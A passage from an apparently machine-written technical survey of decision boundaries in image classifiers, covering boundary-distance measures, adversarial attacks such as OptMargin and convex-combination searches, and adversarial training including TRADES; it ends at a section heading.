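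Song and colleagues call classes like "bird" robust and classes like "horse" vulnerable, and suggest that a robust class fills a larger volume of the input space. They score each class $i$ as follows:

$$R_i = \frac{\text{total distance of the searches that ended in class } i}{\text{total distance of the searches that started in class } i}$$

"Bird" scored 14.0 and "horse" 0.002. Oddly, though, if the boundary moves away from a class's own images, the score's denominator grows and the class appears less robust.

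A more serious problem is that moving an image in a random direction amounts to adding noise, so the searches mainly show how the network classifies very noisy images. An attacker would take the shortest route to the boundary, which a random search almost never finds. Song and colleagues' own results on handwritten digits support this. An adversarially trained network kept 98.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 18.6% for an ordinary network. Yet its overall distance score in random directions was lower (31.7 against 36.2), as was its accuracy under random noise (31.1% against 78.2%).

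The class ranking also depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the score for "frog" from 1.1 to 25.5 and lowered the score for "bird" from 14.0 to 1.8. Anyone who wants to focus a repair on the weakest classes therefore has to measure all the classes again for each network, preferably with an attack that searches for the nearest boundary.

### Which directions lead to a boundary

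Between the nearest boundary and a purely random direction there is a useful middle course, which is to search for the nearest boundary within a chosen set of directions. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, did this by confining DeepFool to a subspace $S$, so that it approximates

$$\min_{\delta \in S} \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{such that the answer at } x + \delta \text{ differs from the answer at } x$$

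The first experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions. A single direction separated the two classes, and the other 99 contained only random noise. A network with ten hidden layers learned the task perfectly. The median distance to the boundary was 2.50 along the useful direction and 102.0 when the search was limited to three random directions perpendicular to it. When DeepFool could combine all 99 noise directions, it found a boundary at a median distance of 12.36. The noise therefore had some effect on the network's output, but the boundary was still about five times as far away as in the useful direction.

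Because the directions useful for classifying real photographs aren't known in advance, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary along spatial frequencies. Low frequencies describe smooth changes of brightness across an image, and high frequencies describe fine detail from one pixel to the next. On handwritten digits and ImageNet, the boundary was close in the low frequencies and far away in the high ones. The distances were more even on CIFAR-10, which suggests that networks trained on it also use fine detail.

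This pattern could have come from the networks' design rather than the data. To find out, they swapped the low and high frequencies of every image, which keeps all the information but makes the pictures unrecognisable to people, and trained new networks on the result. For digits and ImageNet, the near and far directions also swapped, though not exactly. In another test, they removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. The boundary then moved far away in those frequencies, whether the network trained on the filtered images from the start or only for a few extra passes at the end. Its accuracy on the original test images fell by about 3%. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 27.45% on filtered images, because it had boundaries in the high frequencies and removing that detail pushed many images across them.

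These results favour the features account over tilting, at least where the training labels are correct. The boundary was close to the data where the data held information about the class, and it moved away when that information disappeared. Nakkiran's mislabelled black-and-white images are an expected exception, because a network can fit wrong labels only by drawing boundaries through noise.

The same measurements show how easily training can change a boundary. In another artificial dataset, the classes differed by a small amount along one direction and alternated in widely spaced bands along another. When the small difference was less than 0.2, the network did not use it and learned the bands instead. At about 0.5, the network switched abruptly to a single straight boundary. Test accuracy was 100% both before and after the switch, so accuracy would not have revealed it.

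Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues think adversarial training exploits this sensitivity. On CIFAR-10, it changed the training images almost entirely in the low frequencies, but the distance to the boundary grew most in the high frequencies. The network had evidently stopped using fine detail that the attacks had barely changed, so the training did more than repair the boundary at the attacked points.

A smaller intervention had a much narrower effect. A trained CIFAR-10 network was trained a little further after 100 of its training images were replaced with adversarial versions under the correct labels. The boundary moved much farther from those 100 images in the direction of the original attack. It changed far less around 1,000 unaltered images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%. A few correctly labelled adversarial examples can thus repair the boundary near them and leave the rest largely unchanged.

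### Distances in feature space

In the feature space of the last hidden layer, the boundaries are flat and the search for the closest point is a convex problem, which means that a solver can find the true minimum. If $h$ is the feature vector of an image in class $s$, its distance to the boundary with class $t$ is

$$d = \frac{(w_s - w_t) \cdot h + b_s - b_t}{\lVert w_s - w_t \rVert_2}$$

as long as the closest point has no negative features, which this kind of network cannot produce, and no third class scores higher there. This is the score gap divided by a constant for each pair of classes, so score gaps and distances finally measure the same thing.

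*Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) measures how far test images lie from the nearest decision boundary in a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network with 64 features in its last hidden layer. It compares these distances with the distance to the convex hull of the training set, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training images' feature vectors. All the test images lay outside this hull, but mostly not far outside. The first test image, a cat, was 0.508 from the hull and 2.546 from the nearest boundary. The hull was closer than the boundary for 78.3% of test images. In pixel space, a boundary is usually very near and the hull is far away.

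The closest point of the hull also preserved a test image's class better in feature space than in pixel space. Moving each test image to that point in pixel space cut the network's accuracy from over 90% to 33%, while the same move in feature space did not change it. The training images that contributed to the closest point shared the test image's class 78% of the time in feature space and 27% of the time in pixel space.

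The remaining 21.7% of test images were closer to a boundary than to the hull. One shows a bird between parallel wires, and is 0.37 from the boundary and 2.14 from the hull. After Yousefzadeh edited out the wires, the distances were 1.23 and 0.61. People in earlier experiments had also found many of the images with the most extreme values hard to classify. These images are ambiguous, so their position near the boundary is not a fault.

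Adversarial images were even closer to the boundary. One test image was 2.494 from the boundary, but its adversarial version was only 0.0001 from it. Yousefzadeh derived a rule of thumb from cases like this: any input very close to a boundary in feature space is probably adversarial. He reported that a simple threshold on this distance detected the adversarial version of every test image.

The rule may reflect the attacks used in the study more than adversarial examples in general. DeepFool, one of those attacks, stops just after the classifier's answer changes, so the examples it produces lie next to the boundary by design. An attacker who knows the rule can push an example further past the boundary, as Biggio and colleagues advised in 2013 for a different reason. Yousefzadeh acknowledges that it may be possible to design adversarial examples that stay far from the boundary.

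### Adversarial examples that keep their distance

Four years earlier, He, Li and Song had built examples of this kind in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (2018), but they measured distance in input space. They attacked a defence that makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them and takes a majority vote. The defence works against an adversarial example that has barely crossed the boundary, because most of the noisy copies fall back into the correct class.

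Their attack, OptMargin, looks for a small change that also fools the network at 19 points around the altered image. With $m$ for the logit margin, which is positive while the network is still right, the attack minimises

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \sum_{i=1}^{20} \max\big(0,\; m(x' + v_i)\big)$$

Nineteen of the $v_i$ are random perpendicular vectors of equal length, the last is zero, and $c$ weights the errors relative to the size of the change. The sum reaches zero only when the network no longer scores the correct class highest at any of the 20 points.

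The vote gave the right answer for 95% of digits and 71% of CIFAR-10 images altered by a standard attack that stops at the boundary, but for only 1% and 5% of those altered by OptMargin. Moving further past the boundary required little extra change to the CIFAR-10 images, where the average change per colour value rose from 0.82 to 1.13 on a scale of 255. For digits, the average change roughly doubled, which was enough for people to notice, although the original digit remained obvious.

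He and colleagues then measured the distance from each image to a boundary in at least about a thousand random directions. On digits, no threshold on the minimum or median distance separated OptMargin examples from ordinary images. Adversarial examples tended to have the same class across the boundary in most directions, while ordinary images had a wider mix. A second classifier, which used all the distances and neighbouring classes, distinguished the two with 90.4% accuracy. He and colleagues left open whether a better attack could also imitate the surroundings of an ordinary image.

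OptMargin does not directly refute Yousefzadeh's rule, because a point can be far from the boundary in pixels and close to it in features. Another attack in the same comparison is stronger evidence against the rule. It required the wrong class to outscore the correct one by 40, and it succeeded on every image it tried against ordinary networks, with an average change of 2.86 out of 255 on CIFAR-10. In feature space, a large score gap means a large distance from the boundary with the correct class. Closeness to the boundary therefore identifies attacks that don't aim for a large score gap, along with some unaltered but ambiguous images.

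### Where in the network the weakness arises

Chen and colleagues rated a network's robustness without attacking it, by measuring how tightly each class clusters around its centre in feature space and how far apart the centres are. Across ten network designs, the ratings agreed well with attack success rates and took about 1% of the computing time that the attacks needed. But well-separated clusters give little protection if a tiny change to the pixels can move an image from one cluster to another, and whether it can depends on the layers that compute the features.

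Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, located the weakness by retraining parts of networks. They divided each of four convolutional networks into six blocks, ordered from input to output. Then they reset some blocks to random weights and retrained them on PGD examples with the others frozen. On CIFAR-10, retraining the early blocks made an ordinary network much more robust, but retraining only the late blocks did not. Conversely, retraining just the first two blocks of an adversarially trained network on ordinary images removed its robustness and hardly changed its clean accuracy.

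They repeated the test layer by layer on one of the networks. The gains levelled off after the first seven layers, and no single layer accounted for them. On ImageNet the middle blocks also mattered, perhaps because objects fill more of these larger images. The ImageNet result comes from only one architecture, ResNet-50, and a faster form of adversarial training.

Moving the last layer's flat boundaries won't repair much if the early layers turn a small change in pixels into a large change in features.

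Siddiqui and Breuel also compared the features of clean and adversarial images by projecting them onto two-dimensional maps. In ordinary networks, the two groups already differed after an early block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. The attack had produced combinations of features that clean images do not have, rather than simply giving a cat the features of a dog. This result and Yousefzadeh's finding that attacks move images toward the hull of the training set can both be true, because a hull in 64 dimensions also includes vast regions between the training images where no real image lies. The studies also used different features. Siddiqui and Breuel sampled single positions within each image, while Yousefzadeh used one vector for the whole image.

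After adversarial training, the maps of clean and adversarial features nearly coincided. The attacks that still worked evidently turned one normal set of features into another. Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that detectors which look for abnormal features in ordinary networks will fail on adversarially trained ones, so a successful repair can make the remaining errors harder to spot.

### How sharply the boundary bends

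More recent work measures the boundary's shape as well as its distance. In *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, Sun (2025) estimates the boundary's curvature using only the network's answers. An attack first finds two points on the boundary. In the plane containing both points and the original image, Sun assumes that the boundary between them is an arc of a circle. Each candidate circle has a point closest to the image, and these points form a curve. A search along that curve finds where the network's answer changes, and this point identifies the circle that fits. The curvature is one divided by the circle's radius, with the distance from the image to the starting boundary point as the unit. A value near zero means the boundary is almost flat, and a value of 10 means the radius is a tenth of that distance.

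Robust networks had much flatter boundaries than ordinary ones. At the shortest distances compared, the typical curvature (converted from Sun's logarithms) was about 26 for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet and about 1.2 for the most robust of three adversarially trained versions. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.53 for an ordinary network and between 0.04 and 0.19 for seven robust ones. Within the robust group, more robust networks did not always have flatter boundaries. One with a robust accuracy of 83.7% had slightly more curved boundaries than another with 78.8%. Networks built to withstand blur, noise and similar everyday damage had boundaries almost as curved as the ordinary network's.

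This counts against the dimpled-manifold model, which predicts sharper bends after adversarial training, but does not rule it out. On CIFAR-10, the comparison covers only boundary points at least 1 unit from the image in L2 distance, and the sharpest bends might lie closer to the image.

The measured curvature also depends on how well the attack estimates the boundary's orientation. In Sun's tests, the estimate was off by roughly 40 degrees. With four times as many queries for the initial estimate, the typical measured curvature fell by about a quarter. An error of that size is small compared with the gap between ordinary and robust networks, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two similar networks. All the networks tested were residual networks with at most 101 layers, so the results may not apply to today's much larger vision models.

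High curvature also cannot be the weakness itself. The figures above come from attacks that target one particular wrong class. When Sun counted any wrong class as a success, the typical curvature of the ordinary ImageNet network at the same distances fell from about 26 to 0.4. These attacks face a much flatter boundary but generally succeed faster, because they can move toward whichever class is nearest.

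## Searching for errors on the line between two inputs

DeepFool and the flip-point search both start from one image and look for the nearest boundary. A simpler search starts from two inputs, $a$ and $b$, that the network puts in different classes, and looks along the straight line between them. Every point on that line is a convex combination, or weighted average, of the two:

$$x' = \lambda a + (1-\lambda)\, b, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

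The point is $a$ at λ = 1 and $b$ at λ = 0. For photographs, the points in between look like double exposures. The search uses only the network's outputs, so it works without gradients.

### Why the line crosses a boundary

A network's scores are continuous, so a small enough step along the line changes them very little. At $a$, the score of $a$'s class is higher than all the others, and at $b$ it is lower than at least one of them. Somewhere in between, it must tie with another class for the highest score. That other class need not be $b$'s, since the line from a cat to a dog may pass through a region that the network classifies as "frog".

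The search finds where the line crosses a decision boundary by repeatedly halving it. Each step classifies the midpoint and keeps the half whose two ends are classified differently. Sixteen steps narrow a line of length 5 to a segment shorter than 0.0001. If the line crosses several boundaries, the search finds one and does not detect the others.

Suppose a linear classifier has weights of unit length, so that the size of its score equals the distance to the boundary. Input $a$ scores 0.8, input $b$ scores −0.2, and they lie 5 units apart. Along the line, the score is

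$$0.8\lambda - 0.2(1-\lambda) = \lambda - 0.2$$

which is zero at λ = 0.2. Halving tries 0.5 and 0.25, which both get $a$'s class, then 0.125 and 0.1875, which both get $b$'s. After these four steps, the crossing must lie between 0.1875 and 0.25.

The line crosses the boundary at λ = 0.2, which is 4 units from $a$ and 1 unit from $b$. The shortest distances to the boundary are only 0.8 from $a$ and 0.2 from $b$. The distances along the line are five times as long because it runs at about 78 degrees to the shortest route and most of the difference between the two inputs has no effect on the score. The crossing found by a line search is rarely the boundary point closest to either input.

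Real images seem to behave in a similar way. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) identified 200 directions in which the boundaries of two CIFAR-10 networks curved most. They tested one of the networks with noise, and noise along these directions changed far more answers than noise perpendicular to them. They also projected several kinds of change onto the 200 directions. Adversarial changes kept 0.64 and 0.60 of their length in the two networks, random changes kept 0.25, and the difference between two randomly chosen images kept 0.10 and 0.09. The line from one image to another therefore runs less along the sensitive directions than a random line does.

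### DeepDIG

One way to avoid this is to shorten the line. In *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Karimi, Derr and Tang propose DeepDIG, a method that replaces the two real images with two altered versions of a single image, one on each side of the boundary.

To explore the boundary between classes $s$ and $t$, DeepDIG first trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. This one, $A_1$, receives real images of class $s$, and its loss also rewards outputs that the classifier assigns to $t$:

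$$\sum_{x} \lVert x - A_1(x) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \, CE\big(f(A_1(x)),\, t\big)$$

The first term keeps the output close to the original image. The cross-entropy $CE$ falls as the classifier's probability for $t$ rises, and α balances the two terms. Karimi and colleagues chose α = 0.8 after checking how often the outputs fooled the classifier and whether they still looked like real images.

A second autoencoder slightly changes these outputs so that the classifier assigns them to $s$ again. DeepDIG then repeatedly halves the line between the two altered images until the probabilities of $s$ and $t$ at the midpoint differ by less than 0.0001. If a midpoint falls into a third class, the search ends without a result. Running the whole procedure again from $t$ to $s$ gives a second set of borderline points for the same boundary. The loss discourages large changes but does not cap them, so these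 points are not guaranteed to stay within a fixed perturbation budget.

Karimi and colleagues tested DeepDIG on six networks, two each for classifying handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and CIFAR-10 photographs. They explored the boundaries between 1s and 2s, trousers and pullovers, and cars and birds. For comparison, they also halved the line between real training images, pairing each image either at random or with the nearest one across the boundary in feature space. The table shows the share of searches that reached a borderline point, as a range across the two networks for each dataset.

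| Dataset | DeepDIG | Random pairs | Nearest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7–99.2% | 48.5–79.3% | 22.5–86.5% |
| FashionMNIST | 93.2–98.9% | 16.0–30.6% | 8.4–33.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.6–73.7% | 12.1–14.0% | 13.6–38.5% |

On CIFAR-10, about 87% of the searches between random pairs of cars and birds reached a point that the network assigned to a third class. Those lines crossed decision boundaries, but a search restricted to cars and birds could not use the crossings. Choosing closer pairs did not reliably help, and on one of the digit networks it more than halved the success rate.

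When the searches between real images did succeed, they produced overlays, such as trousers and a pullover in the same picture. DeepDIG's points looked like ordinary members of the class they started from, although the CIFAR-10 images lost their colours. A crossing is evidence of a fault only if the point still plainly belongs to one class, so DeepDIG's points are much better evidence than the overlays. However, Karimi and colleagues judged the images by eye and did not ask independent raters to label them.

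### Counting label changes

Karimi and colleagues then used the borderline points to estimate how complicated each boundary is. They drew lines between pairs of these points, classified $m$ points $p_1, \dots, p_m$ along each line, and counted how often the answer $C$ changed from one to the next:

$$O = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} \mathbb{1}\big[C(p_k) \neq C(p_{k+1})\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the answers differ and 0 otherwise, and the final score is the average over many pairs. If the boundary were flat, the gap between the two classes' scores would change at a constant rate along the line, so it could change sign only once. Repeated sign changes show that the boundary folds back and forth across the line. A boundary that bulges smoothly to one side would still get a low score, so the score measures folding more than curvature. It also depends on $m$, since sampling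 the same line twice as densely roughly halves it.

For feature space, they trained a linear support vector machine on the network's features. This classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary and the widest possible margin. They measured how far test images and borderline points lay from this boundary, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how often the classifier labeled them correctly. A borderline point's correct label was the class of the image it started from.

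| Network | Test accuracy | Label changes per 100 points | Distance: test / borderline | Linear accuracy: test / borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.75% | 3.7 | 0.94 / 0.25 | 99.2% / 39.7% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 97.57% | 1.8 | 0.92 / 0.29 | 99.7% / 58.4% |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 89.11% | 3.5 | 0.77 / 0.18 | 99.4% / 37.1% |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 88.24% | 1.7 | 0.91 / 0.26 | 99.0% / 83.3% |
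| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 82.68% | 3.5 | 0.69 / 0.12 | 99.5% / 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | 84.71% | 3.8 | 0.55 / 0.06 | 99.7% / 38.5% |

As expected, the borderline points were much closer to the flat boundary than the test images were. On digits and clothing, the convolutional networks were slightly more accurate than the fully connected ones, but their predictions changed about twice as often along the lines. Karimi and colleagues suggest that a practitioner might prefer the fully connected networks for their simpler boundaries, but they did not test whether those networks resist attacks any better.

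The accuracy on borderline points is hard to interpret. Karimi and colleagues first define a higher value as a sign of a more complicated boundary, but later treat a lower value as the sign. The later reading fits the data better, since networks with more label changes mostly had lower accuracy. But the classifier scores the two classes almost equally at these points, so an accuracy of about 50% would be unsurprising whatever the shape of the boundary. Their explanation for GoogLeNet's slightly higher count is also doubtful, because they attribute it partly to an excessive number of parameters, and GoogLeNet has 6.2 million while the ResNet has 21.3 million.

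They also ran DeepDIG on all 45 pairs of digits for the convolutional network. Among the pairs that include 0, the boundary with 9 was the most complicated and the boundary with 5 was the least, which makes sense because 0 and 9 both contain a loop. They propose using these comparisons to decide which classes need more training examples.

### Lines within a class

A line between two images of the same class need not cross a decision boundary, so a crossing is more interesting when it occurs. Fawzi and colleagues found that, for an ImageNet network, about 80% of random mixtures of two images with the same predicted class kept that class, but mixtures of five or more images usually did not. In the ship-and-plane network that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary studied, 89% of the lines between correctly classified ships stayed within the "ship" class along their whole length. Each of these ships had such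 lines to at least 220 others, and a chain of these lines connected every pair.

Fawzi and colleagues also searched for indirect paths that stayed within the class. When the midpoint of a line fell outside the class, their algorithm made the smallest change that brought it back, then repeated the process on each half. They tried 1,000 pairs of real images with the same predicted class, 1,000 pairs in which one image was an adversarial example, and 1,000 in which one was random noise altered so that the network put it in the same class as the other image. The algorithm found a path for every pair. Gu (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, also found a path between same-class inputs in every case studied, both in input space and in the network's hidden layers.

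The paths to adversarial examples are evidence against the idea that these examples lie in scattered, isolated pockets. If an image of a cat altered to be classified as a dog lay in an isolated pocket, no path could connect it to images of real dogs while staying in the region classified as "dog". The evidence isn't conclusive, because the algorithm checks only a sample of points along each path. Its detours are also small adversarial changes, so the connections it finds could be very narrow.

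Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning*, turned the same idea into a convexity score for each class. They took pairs of examples from class $c$, mixed their feature vectors in random proportions to get $n$ points $\hat{x}_i$, and computed the share that the network still assigned to $c$:

$$\kappa_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(\hat{x}_i) = c\big]$$

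The experiment on AudioSet used 2,000 mixtures per class. AudioSet is a collection of about two million short video clips labelled with 527 types of sound. Classes with higher scores tended to lose a smaller share of their performance under PGD attack. Simple sounds such as sirens and bells were more robust than traffic or machinery. Some classes with low scores were also robust, apparently because their examples were packed densely in feature space.

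The score depends heavily on which layer supplies the features. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, prove that in the last hidden layer, the set of points that a network assigns to a class is always convex. Scores there are linear in the features, so for any two feature vectors $u$ and $v$ and any rival class $k$,

$$f_c(x') - f_k(x') = \lambda\,[f_c(u) - f_k(u)] + (1-\lambda)\,[f_c(v) - f_k(v)]$$

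where $x'$ is now the mixture of $u$ and $v$. If $c$ leads at both ends, both terms on the right are positive, and $c$ also leads everywhere in between. At this layer, only endpoints that the network already misclassifies can bring the score below 1, and a low score is then a sign of ordinary errors. The score carries information about the shape of the boundary only if the features come from an earlier layer.

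Tětková and colleagues measured convexity layer by layer, passing ten evenly spaced mixtures of each pair through the rest of the network. They found approximate convexity in networks for images, sound, text, human movement and medical images. Fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) generally increased convexity. The fine-tuned network was best at recognising the classes that had been more convex beforehand. This connects convexity with accuracy on ordinary inputs, but the evidence connecting it with robustness still comes mainly from the audio results.

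### What convex-combination attacks mix

"Convex-combination attack" refers to several methods that set very different limits on how much an input can change. Bisection between real images of two classes can change an image by any amount up to the full distance between the two. Other image attacks use mixtures of classes only as an aid and keep the change to the attacked image within an ordinary perturbation budget.

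*Admix* (2021) adds a small portion of other images to the attacked image whenever it computes a gradient, but keeps the original label. This is meant to produce a change that also fools networks the attacker can't access. When plain half-and-half style mixing replaced this small addition, success rates across seven networks ranged from 7.2% to 71.8%. *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2022) averages images from several classes into a virtual image that may belong to none of them, then uses it to guide the attack. Including more classes generally made the attack more effective.

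Mixup trains networks on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions. *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (2021) creates training data for mixup by perturbing two images within an L∞ budget and blending them. It searches over both the perturbations and the blending weight λ for the result that is worst for the network.

Mixing a clean input with its own perturbed version is much more restrictive. If the attack has added a change $\delta$ to $x$, then

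$$\lambda x + (1-\lambda)(x+\delta) = x + (1-\lambda)\,\delta$$

The mixture is the same change at reduced strength, so it stays within the same budget as $\delta$. Bisecting this line can tighten an estimate of the distance to the boundary. If a change of length 0.5 fools the network and the answer switches 60% of the way along, the boundary is at most 0.3 from the clean input. AVmixup uses such lines for training. *Masking and Mixing Adversarial Training* (2023) describes it as picking a point uniformly at random between the clean image and an adversarial one.

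In *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025) tested compressed networks with an attack they called Mixup, which partly exploits changes of scale. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced an ordinary VGG16 network's accuracy from 89.8% to 71.5% at ε = 0.025 and to 16.1% at ε = 0.75. A compressed version, trained with a penalty that keeps each layer from amplifying some directions much more than others, scored 87.6% and 81.3% at the same values of ε.

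The compressed network loses this advantage under an L2 version of FGSM. At ε = 0.3, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 35.0% for the ordinary network. The two attacks may not measure ε in the same way, but a network with 81% accuracy under Mixup and 33% under FGSM is hardly robust in general. Schotthöfer and colleagues suggest that the gain under Mixup comes from resistance to changes of scale, but they did not test this.

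Another construction gives every feature its own mixing weight:

$$x'_i = \lambda_i a_i + (1-\lambda_i)\, b_i$$

Li, Qi and colleagues build their attack, FeaCP, on this idea in *Adversarial Adaptive Neighborhood with Feature Importance-Aware Convex Interpolation*. FeaCP starts from correctly classified examples of different classes and accounts for each feature's importance. The resulting input can lie anywhere in the box with $a$ and $b$ at opposite corners, so the search is much freer than on a line but still confined to values between two real examples.

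In the linear example, this freedom could remove the whole overestimate. Suppose the inputs have two features and only the first affects the score. Then $a$ and $b$ differ by 1 in the first feature and by about 4.9 in the second. Setting $\lambda_1 = 0.2$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$ changes only the first feature and reaches the boundary 0.8 away from $a$, the shortest possible distance. A deep network has no obvious division between relevant and irrelevant features, so the benefit depends on how well the attack estimates each feature's importance.

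Li, Qi and colleagues designed FeaCP to repair existing networks. They fine-tune a network on FeaCP's examples instead of retraining it from scratch, and report competitive results on several datasets and networks.

No one seems to have published tests of the same convex-combination attack on both photographs and sentiment text. The average of two photographs is still an image, but two film reviews can't be averaged into a sentence, so methods for text have to mix the vectors that represent words or generate new sentences near the boundary. *Enhancing Effectiveness and Robustness in a Low-Resource Regime via Decision-Boundary-aware Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that training on text generated near the boundary made classifiers more resistant to word substitutions, including on film reviews.

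### When a crossing is a fault

A crossing is an error only if the network's answer there is wrong, and a mixed image may have no right answer. Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, showed 81 people mixtures of two CIFAR-10 images, told them which two classes each contained, and asked them to estimate the proportions. The median estimate for half-and-half images was about right, but estimates varied widely from image to image. People judged one even mixture of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and another of a car and a bird to be 87% car.

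Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 1, and it averaged 0.79 when one image made up 90% of the mixture, 0.72 at 75% and 0.63 at 50%. In a small follow-up, eight people could choose any class, and some gave weight to classes that were not in the mixture. So when a network predicts "frog" somewhere on the line between a cat and a dog, it may be responding to something that people can see too. CIFAR-10 images are small and blurry, and sharper photographs might give clearer results.

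A change of answer halfway between two images is poor evidence of a defect in the network. A change close to one of the images is better evidence, but the mixing ratio alone does not show that the network is wrong. In the linear example, the network gives $a$'s class to a mixture that is only 25% $a$. This may not be a mistake, because people's judgements of a mixture can also differ from its ratio. When Collins and colleagues showed people a mixture of 25% dog and 75% aeroplane, the average estimate was 42% dog. A fairer test would be to show people the mixture just beyond the point where the network's answer changes, and count an error only if they agree on a class and the network gives a different one.

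Even a clear error may not matter if it lies far from any real input. FeaCP relies on the assumption that the path between two well-separated examples crosses the boundary in a region with little data, where adversarial examples are common. But ordinary inputs seldom fall in such a region. For example, photographs rarely show an even blend of a car and a bird, except in reflections. An attacker can create such a blend, but not within a small perturbation budget.

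A line search can also make an input look safer than it is, because the crossing on the line may be farther away than the nearest point on the boundary. In the linear example, the crossing is 4 units from $a$ and 1 unit from $b$, so an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 cannot reach it from either input. Input $a$ is safe at this budget, since its nearest boundary is 0.8 away. But $b$ is only 0.2 from the boundary, so an attacker who moves directly toward it can change the class of $b$ with less than half the budget.

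## Training image classifiers on adversarial examples near the boundary

To move a network's decision boundary, researchers find points where its answer changes and add them to training with their correct labels. The standard method, adversarial training, makes networks partly resistant to adversarial examples but somewhat lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. Since 2018, researchers have tried to improve this tradeoff by focusing on the examples nearest the boundary, but they disagree about whether training should emphasize those examples more or less.

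### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The outer minimization trains the network to reduce the inner maximum, which is the highest loss an attack within the budget can cause. If training could bring this maximum close to zero for every image, no attack within the budget would succeed on those images. But nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so training uses PGD to approximate it. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that the network resists attacks that PGD misses.

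Each training step uses a batch of images, typically 128. Projected gradient descent (PGD) alters each image to raise the network's loss while the weights stay fixed. For example, it may take ten steps of 2/255 and limit the total change in each pixel value to 8/255. The optimiser then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on the altered images, using their original labels. PGD uses the updated network to alter the next batch. Ten attack steps and one weight update take about eleven times as many gradient calculations as an ordinary training step.

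This procedure treats the altered images as fixed data, although the worst change to an image depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the attack has found the change that maximises the loss, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, computed on that altered image, is then also the gradient of the maximum loss. PGD may not find the true maximum, so the justification is only approximate.

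The earlier linear cat classifier, which has 100 weights of 0.1, shows the effect of such a step. It gives one image a score of 0.5. An attack with ε = 0.03 lowers every input by 0.03, which reduces the score to 0.2. With the usual logistic loss, ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to its input $x_i$, while adversarial training changes it in proportion to $x_i - 0.03$. An input of 0.05 raises its weight under both methods, but an input of 0.02 raises it under ordinary training and lowers it under adversarial training. The adversarial step therefore reduces the weight on patterns that the attacker can reverse, which are the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

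A deep network trained on adversarial examples has to separate the small boxes of possible alterations around each image, not just the images themselves. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a robust boundary can be much more complicated than an ordinary one, and found that networks needed far more capacity to learn it.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

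$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. These are the only two kinds of input that count toward the robust error, so they add up to it.

Clean and robust accuracy are enough to work out both parts. Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025), in *MemLoss*, trained the same architecture, ResNet-18, in several ways on CIFAR-10 and attacked each network with AutoAttack at 8/255. Their accuracies give these errors:

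| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.48% | 94.52% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 15.84% | 38.33% | 54.17% |
| TRADES | 17.15% | 34.01% | 51.16% |

TRADES is the training method that Zhang and colleagues derived from the split. Compared with adversarial training, it accepted 1.3 points more natural error and removed 4.3 points of boundary error. (As with any measurement by attack, these boundary errors are lower bounds.)

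The method minimises two terms, one for each kind of error. In the form now used for many classes, they are

$$L(x, y) + \beta \; KL\big(p(x)\,\Vert\, p(x')\big)$$

where $p$ is the network's list of class probabilities and $x'$ is an altered image within the budget. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $KL$ is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they diverge, and the attack chooses $x'$ to make it as large as possible. Raising β favours robustness over clean accuracy, and a typical value is 5 or 6. The divergence ignores the label. If the network takes a cat for a dog, this term encourages it to keep answering "dog" when someone alters the image.

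Zhang and colleagues proved that, for two classes, a loss of this kind gives an upper bound on the robust error, and that no tighter bound of its type holds for every dataset. Their method, TRADES, reached about 57% robust accuracy in a setting where earlier defences had reached at most about 47%. It also won a 2018 competition with some 2,000 submissions.

### Why clean accuracy can fall

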